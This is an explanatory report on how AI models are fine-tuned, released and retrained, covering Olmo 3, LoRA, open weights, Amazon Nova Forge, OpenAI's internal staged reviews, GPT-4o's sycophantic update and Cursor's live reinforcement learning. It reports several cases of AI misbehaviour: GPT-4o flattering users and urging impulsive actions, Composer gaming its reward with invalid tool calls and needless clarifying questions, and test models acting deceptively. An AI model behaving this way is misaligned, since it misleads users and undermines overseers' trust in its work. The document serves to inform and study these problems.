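# How AI systems keep changing after release, and what fine-tuning does to their behaviour

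## How an AI model is trained, released and trained again

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The organisation that first trains and releases a model, its original developer, trains it in several rounds. After release, the original developer can train it further, and so can customers or members of the public who have access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them. Most of this later training is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further, usually on far less data than the original training used.

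Few developers document the whole sequence, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did so for its language model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timetable for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights. Training began with 5.5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), which took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. The team then did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, on material chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and merged the results. About a day of training on long documents completed the base model, which continues text fluently but has had little practice as an assistant. Nine more days turned it into Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At 2 dollars per processor-hour, the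 56 days would cost about 2.75 million dollars, not counting the research needed to develop the training method.

Ai2 then ran the last kind of training for longer and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. From the same base it made Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which gives short, direct answers. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study that draws on these models, lists four successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) on the way to the Instruct version, all downloadable. VentureBeat reported that the 3.1 models appeared first on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and in Ai2's own chat playground, and that access for other companies' software would follow. Ai2's download page, *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, includes a permissive licence and instructions for training the model further.

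According to Ai2, the software company AISquared fine-tuned its Bolt Instruct models from Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. The models come in three sizes and are used for business tasks such as document processing. AISquared is a downstream modifier, a term for anyone other than the original developer who changes a model. Bolt's weights, like Olmo's, are open to download, so AISquared's clients can train the models again.

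### The stages

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the training, release and retraining of a model into six stages. The stages often overlap, and different organisations may carry them out.

Developers first collect raw data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful or private content. For Olmo 3, Ai2 drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. During pre-training, the model then learns a broad range of information and patterns from this data. Leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months at this stage, while Ai2 used 1,024 for Olmo 3.

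Post-training refines the base model for use. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, usually happens at this stage. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse part of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million worked examples and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

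In system integration, developers combine one or more models with other software to make a product. They then deploy the product, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or to customers and the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deployment from model release, which gives others access to the model itself, by download or through a programming interface. In the last stage, monitoring and updates, developers collect feedback and performance data and correct problems, often by training the model again with more fine-tuning.

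### How fine-tuning moves the weights

Suppose a law firm wants a model to summarise contracts in its house style. It assembles a few thousand contracts, each with a summary by one of its lawyers. The training software feeds in a contract, and the model, with its current weights, assigns a probability to every possible next token of the summary. The software then calculates the error, or loss, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the lawyer wrote. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, 0.7 if it was 50% and 0.1 if it was 90%.

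Next the software works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of contracts. In symbols, fine-tuning looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i),\qquad \text{starting from } \theta=\theta_0 .$$

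Here θ stands for the weights, θ₀ for the released weights, xᵢ and yᵢ for the N new inputs and their correct answers, and ℓ for the loss on one example. A single step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient and η sets the step size. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the pre-trained weights, and expresses the same goal as maximising the log-probability of the correct answers instead of minimising the loss.

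The loss L is averaged over only the new examples. Two settings of the weights that summarise contracts equally well therefore have the same L, even if one still refuses to help with a nerve agent and the other complies. Minimising L does not favour either one. Because the same weights serve many tasks, a step that improves summaries can also change how the model does arithmetic, writes Portuguese or refuses requests, and L does not measure those changes. Safety training can therefore weaken even when the new data are harmless.

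A limited number of small training steps from θ₀ may leave most earlier behaviour roughly unchanged. But the training formula does nothing to preserve that behaviour unless the developer adds something to it, such as examples of the old behaviour or a penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and LoRA

The word "fine-tuning" covers several procedures. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 ways of adapting an existing model. The paper points out that authors use "fine-tuning" for updating all the weights, for updating some while the rest stay fixed, and for training a small add-on. It helps to ask separately where the error signal comes from and which parameters change.

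In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from correct answers that someone supplies, as the law firm did. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying supplied answers. Something grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more probable. The grades may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Ai2 also used a method between these two, direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

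Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a programming tool, used reinforcement learning on another company's model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It continued pre-training on a mix of data that was mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning in close copies of real programming sessions. For each task, the model made a group of attempts. The methods Cursor adapted subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of four attempts succeed, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the successes count as +0.5 and the failures as −0.5; if all four score the same, that group doesn't change the weights. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores, but Cursor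 dropped this step because it magnifies trivial differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

Like a loss, a reward can leave some of a model's behaviour unchecked. During training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal but none of its other tools, and it occasionally added rewards to correct such habits. It also used a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Such a penalty usually compares the model with its version from before reinforcement learning, so it comes closer to protecting old behaviour than the basic training formula does. But the training procedure computes the penalty on text the model produces for the training tasks, in this case programming, so it still largely misses behaviour that doesn't arise in programming.

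Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, concerns which numbers move, and it works with either kind of signal. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Hu and colleagues leave such a matrix W₀ fixed and add to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then uses the same objective but updates only A and B.

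The saving is mostly in memory and storage. Hu and colleagues customised GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, using a rank of 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each layer. This cut the file for a customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions, plus the original model they share, would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

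The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can alter all 16.8 million weights, though only in patterns that eight directions can express. The 0.4% figure therefore does not limit how much the model's behaviour can change. Engineers usually add the product to the original matrix once training ends, a procedure that *BaLoRA* (2026) restates. The result is an ordinary set of weights, the same size as before.

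### Who holds the weights

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on the form of release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that stay wholly private to models published with all their data and code. For later training, the differences that matter most lie between these four forms:

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Who can change them |
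|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The developer | The developer |
| API (an interface through which other software sends requests) | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | The developer | The developer, and customers through training data they supply |
| Open weights | Everyone who has downloaded a copy | Each holder, for their own copy |

A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers change a model without possessing it. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the altered copy. *Data Language Models* (2026) describes such a service for Schema-1, a model for business tables, in which each customer's training run produces a separate checkpoint that no other customer can reach and leaves the shared base model unchanged. Because the weights never leave the developer's machines, the developer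 can refuse a data set, test the altered copy or shut it down.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how the model is changed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can copy, modify and redistribute downloaded weights without the original developer seeing it. Hosting sites can delete a file, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Developers can give up this control soon after announcing a model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to TechTarget's *Kimi K3, Chinese open-weight models challenge AI status quo*.

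When a model's weights are open, companies other than its developer and users can also hold copies. Many businesses pay a hosting platform to run such models for them. Fortune (2026) cites spending data from the company Ramp, in which the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Downloading a model doesn't always give people what they need to study how it was made. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-source model should include enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify it, and that many open-weight releases offer much less. Olmo 3 is unusual because it includes its data and intermediate checkpoints.

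### A model and the system around it

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. Systems may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools.

A model's weights and the system around them can change independently. A company that wants answers about its own products can fine-tune a model on its documents, or it can leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model with each question. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes these as the two main routes to a specialised product and notes that retrieval has less influence than fine-tuning over the model's learned abilities.

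The software around a model can affect its performance nearly as much as a long course of training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing real software faults in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it in its own harness (the tools and instructions around the model), while Kimi's developer reported 73.0. Composer 2, a version of Kimi K2.5 with additional training, scored 73.7 in Cursor's harness. The two Kimi measurements may differ in other settings too, but the gap of about eight points between them is nearly as large as the gain from the training.

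The distinction between a model and the system around it also determines which safeguards go with the model when someone else obtains it. A filter is part of the system, so someone who downloads open weights gets the model without it. Any refusals then have to come from the weights themselves, which the new holder can retrain.

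## Why development and deployment overlap

Development and deployment overlap for several reasons. A model whose weights stay fixed after release loses accuracy as the world changes. Other people build on released models because adapting one costs far less than training a new one. Some companies sell access to models before their training is finished, and developers' own staff use models before the public can.

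### Fixed models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's errors change with age, which they defined as the time since it was last trained on then-current data. They tested four common kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. They paired each model with each of 32 sets of dated records, giving 128 pairs. The records covered the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares.

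The team then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one it picked a random date t₀, trained the predictor on the year before that date and tested it on data from Δt days later. The measure of ageing was a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome):

$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)} .$$

A ratio of 1 means the old model is as accurate as it was when new. If a weather model's typical error starts at 3 degrees, a ratio of 2 means the error has grown to about 4.2 degrees.

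Performance declined with age in 91% of the pairs. This figure doesn't measure how much they declined, and the patterns varied a lot. In some pairs the error rose slowly, while in others it stayed flat for a year and then rose sharply. In a third group the median error hardly changed but the spread widened, so a check of average accuracy would have missed the problem. On one data set the neural network began to fail after a year of good results, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

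Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from change in the data and that its causes lie in the models. That seems too strong, because a fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so its expected error can only change if the data change in some way. The team excluded data sets with abrupt jumps in the outcome, but smaller shifts could remain. The experiment does show that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate such shifts, and that an operator can't tell from the data alone when a model will fail.

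The decline can be severe in high-stakes uses such as medicine. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, used public hospital records to rebuild two commercial approaches to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only some of the rebuilt models deteriorated. In the most notable case, the score fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, on a scale where 1 means patients are ranked perfectly by risk and 0.5 is chance.

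Both studies are from 2022, and neither tested a large language model. Language models have a form of the same problem because their training text stops at some date. The system around the model can look up newer facts, so retraining isn't the only remedy.

For small predictors, retraining is the natural fix, but it needs a signal that the model has aged, a reliable automatic procedure and a steady supply of recent correct answers. An airline knows within hours how late a flight was, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Choosing the training data is also difficult, because a longer history captures more seasons but includes more outdated records. In one weather test, a network trained on three months of data had error peaks that were higher and more seasonal than when it was trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues write that many high-risk industries,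 including health care, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining because of its side effects.

One of those side effects appeared in the team's model of hospital waiting times, where the influence of patients' age and gender on the prediction changed in size, and even in direction, depending on when the model was trained. A fairness check on one version is therefore weak evidence about the fairness of the next.

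As a model ages, records collected while it was in use become the next training set, so data from deployment return to development. The model's operator or supplier holds the weights and decides when to retrain. The next section describes how developers of large models update them and learn from their use.

### Each release starts a family of derivatives

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as GPT-4 costs around 100 million dollars. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model pays only to adapt it. Fine-tuning also needs far less data. An example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, used 86,000 rows of training data to adapt a 14-billion-weight model to questions about energy markets, whereas Olmo 3's base model needed trillions of tokens. Hacker and colleagues observe that this division of labour blurs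 the line between developers, who build general models, and deployers, who apply them.

Most of the visible activity is on Hugging Face. The site had more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in autumn 2026. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. It had 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 40,000 in all.

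These counts are uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's number. Part of the gap may come from what each company counts. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that by mid-2025 over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while over 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. Hugging Face's own figures are not entirely consistent either. Subtracting the 2026 additions from the August total leaves about 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of the year, no more than the site had reported for mid-2025. Either the counting rule changed or people deleted some of the models.

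A model can be derived from another without any further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and adds training, quantisation or merging. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, yet the whole tree came to 146 derivatives over five generations.

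Many derivatives have few users, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only those with more than five downloads. Qwen still leads on this count, and its share grew throughout 2025. The raw totals overstate how many distinct, working fine-tunes exist, but they also leave out every model that a company fine-tunes and keeps private.

#### How well authors document lineage

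On Hugging Face, a model's author can use a field in its description to name its parent, the model it was derived from. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, treats these declarations as the most reliable evidence of parentage. A family tree built from them will omit any fine-tuned model whose author left the field empty.

Derivative models tend to have shorter documentation than the models they came from. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the page that describes a model's uses, performance and risks. The median card had 238 words and the shortest had 11 characters. Models with a recorded parent or child nearly always had a card, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically",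 which suggests that fine-tuning software wrote at least some of the text.

Licences also differed between parent and child models in 15% of 320,065 recorded links, and most of the changes were from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence agreement, which also restricts certain uses. Where the licence changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. A parent model's licence is therefore weak evidence of the terms on which people use its grandchildren.

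Gaps in documentation affect what researchers can study. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models. After filtering these by keyword, Han and Takahashi had a language model check whether each remaining description covered the task, training method, data and safety. They then reviewed the top-scoring descriptions by hand and picked a varied set of models to test. They acknowledge that this sample isn't random and favours publicly documented fine-tunes. Results from these models may not carry over to poorly described ones, which outside users most need to know about.

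Here the finished weights cross the boundary, and other people begin development again on copies that they control.

### Customers join before training ends

AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service that lets customers start earlier in training, from checkpoints that Amazon saved during the pre-training, mid-training or post-training of its Nova models. Mid-training comes between the other two and uses more selective material, much like Olmo 3's runs on mathematics and code. The service cost 100,000 dollars a year at launch, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the early customers. Ai2 gives away intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, so Nova Forge is new mainly because it sells such access to an otherwise closed commercial model.

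What the customer contributes depends on the stage, as AWS describes it:

- At the pre-training checkpoint, customers with large volumes of unlabelled text add it to the training data. AWS considers the model most receptive to new subjects at this point.
- In mid-training, customers with less text do the same, with smaller training steps.
- For supervised fine-tuning, they bring requests paired with good responses. They can start from a base model they have already customised, from Nova's own base model or from the version that Amazon has trained to follow instructions.
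- For reinforcement learning, they bring the grader. Nova Forge sends the model's attempts to software in the customer's own environment, such as a physics simulator or an in-house testing system, and uses the scores that come back.

The reason for joining early is the weakness of the basic training formula in the previous section, which counts only errors on the new examples. AWS says that organisations that continue pre-training on their own data alone often run into catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Nova Forge lets them mix in data that Amazon has selected. In simplified form, training then minimises

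$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{customer}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{Amazon}}(\theta),$$

where λ is the weight given to Amazon's data. With λ at zero, this is the basic formula again. With a higher λ, a step that damages the model's general abilities raises the loss, provided that Amazon's examples exercise the ability in question. The cost is that each step does less for the customer's own subject. AWS presents the mixing as a way to minimise forgetting, but the customers' testimonials on its page concern performance on their own tasks and don't measure how much the models forgot.

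An ordinary fine-tune starts from a model that its developer finished and released. A model built from a pre-training checkpoint shares only its early training with the released model, so Amazon's tests of its finished Nova models are less informative about models built this way. Safety training usually comes in post-training, so a customer who starts from an earlier checkpoint can't assume the model has had it. AWS offers tools for adding safeguards, but the customer has to apply them.

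With Nova Forge, Amazon gives customers access to unfinished model weights, and customers contribute their own data to the training. AWS says the resulting model stays in the customer's own AWS account, so the customer controls how to use it while Amazon's machines host it. When Nova Forge launched, Amazon also gave its customers early access to two newer models, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, so they could start building applications before general release.

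### Staff use models before release

AI companies use models for practical work, much of it programming, well before the public sees them. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models write over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI said the share of its computing power that goes to writing AI code internally had grown a hundredfold over six months.

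A model that writes code for training and testing later models is in deployment, because people rely on its output, but it is also taking part in development. A fault in that code can reach the public through a later model even if the first model never leaves the company. Models under test also affected outside computer systems during 2026, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again—this time with a heap of deception* reported.

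Companies can change their plans for a model during internal deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model over safety concerns. It later improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use. This was voluntary, and Transformer notes that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after one of the incidents behind it. Outsiders had already heard about the model's results in mathematics, with no mention of its problems.

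#### OpenAI's staged reviews

In November 2026 OpenAI set out a more formal arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances to the next:

1. In research, staff train, test and use the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. Frontier training runs without live internet access.
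2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work.
3. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access.

During research, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the company depends more on the model behaving well and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, adds that employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Good behaviour in a sandbox is limited evidence of how a model will behave with that access, so there is good reason to review the model again.

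The arrangement still leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but it doesn't commit to either in every case. It also says it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It's unclear how close the company has come to that standard.

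#### What outsiders can see

Only the developer holds the weights during internal deployment, so it also decides most of what others learn about that deployment. California requires the largest developers to send the state their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Transformer, the assessments stay confidential and the law doesn't set minimum content for them.

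OpenAI has also agreed to give access to four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will be able to use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what they need. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine some models that aren't yet public.

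This would let outsiders observe training while it is under way. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its verdict may be biased, but the restrictions on Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement.

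The table sets these routes side by side, together with the hosted fine-tuning services of the previous section.

| Route | Who acts | Stage | Do the weights change? | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining an aged model | The operator or its supplier | After deployment | Yes | The operator and supplier; users see only different outputs |
| Fine-tuning downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | After release | Yes, in that copy | The holder; others only if the holder publishes the result |
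| Hosted fine-tuning | A customer supplies data and the developer trains | After release | Yes, in a separate copy | The developer; the customer sees its data and the altered model's answers |
| Training from an unfinished checkpoint | A customer, on the developer's platform | During pre-, mid- or post-training | Yes, in a separate copy | Mainly the customer |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | Before release | Not through use alone, though training may continue | The developer; chosen assessors and some regulators see part |

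## What happens when the developer keeps changing a released model

OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT by replacing the weights on its own machines, often under the same model name. Users' next messages go to the new version without them having to install anything. A developer that holds the weights can therefore fix or introduce a fault for every user within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

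OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates within a year, mostly to change the model's personality and make it more helpful. The late April 2025 update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

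Each update involves new post-training. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and for being liked by users. The weight given to each reward shapes how the model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI changed how training used feedback from users, memory of past chats and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

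A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}+w\,R_{\text{thumbs}},$$

and a user announces a plan to put all their savings into a friend's business. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips at 0.375. If w starts at 0.1 and three separate changes each add 0.1, any one of them is harmless, but all three together take w to 0.4 and training starts to favour flattery.

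#### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before launch. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also included high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, the few users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tried talking to it said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

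OpenAI relied on good numbers despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test.

Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 2 points in 98 of every 100 conversations and lowers it by 50 points in the other two. The average still rises by almost a point. Even that drop might not show up in real ratings, since someone whose anger the chatbot has encouraged may be pleased with the answer at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over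 time.

#### Withdrawal and later changes

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. This reduced much of the effect without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

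OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

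Outside researchers have since measured related behaviour in later models. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user drawn to conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, weighted by severity. But ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

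*DelusionEval* (2026) tracked GPT models over a longer period and found no steady improvement. The prevalence of delusion-linked behaviour rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. Sycophancy only returned to roughly its GPT-4 Turbo level of 21%. These studies compare whole models, so they can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's new launch rules, but they suggest that a newer version isn't necessarily better on every trait.

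### Training on live use

User reactions can also enter training continuously. Cursor, the programming-tool company, does this with two products. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that can produce a new checkpoint every five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users.
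2. Its software records how they respond to the model's work, collecting billions of tokens per cycle.
3. Cursor converts the reactions into rewards.
4. It calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
5. It runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for regressions.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the loop starts again.

Live use also supplies what Cursor's simulated programming sessions can't easily copy, namely the person giving the instructions.

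The reward for Tab is easier to follow. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and a suggestion that nobody wants interrupts the programmer. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance that the user accepts it is at least 25%. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

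$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25 .$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other places in the code.

To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

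Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives to that action, R is the reward and J is the average reward. In effect, training makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The average has to come from actions by the model being trained. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to collect fresh data as part of each training step. For Tab, this took between 1.5 and 2 hours per step in September 2025.

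The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and all of them concern how well the tool works for programmers.

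#### Two errors in the reward

Live training also taught Composer two bad habits. One involved tool calls, which the model must issue in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

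The other error came from a reward that depended partly on the edits Composer made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

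Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more common but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done. The argument is reasonable for programming, where code eventually has to run. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the GPT-4o update suggests that people's immediate reactions can be a poor guide to what is good for them.

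Frequent updates make these changes harder to manage. OpenAI needed about two days of general use to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release nine more checkpoints in that time. Automated tests can be run at that pace, but there isn't time for long conversations with expert testers, who had sensed a problem with GPT-4o.

Composer 2.5, like Composer 2, builds on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. As Cursor adds more of its own training, Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5 become less informative about Cursor's product.

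### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

An early attempt to measure such changes from outside came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Some of their results were:

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
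|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
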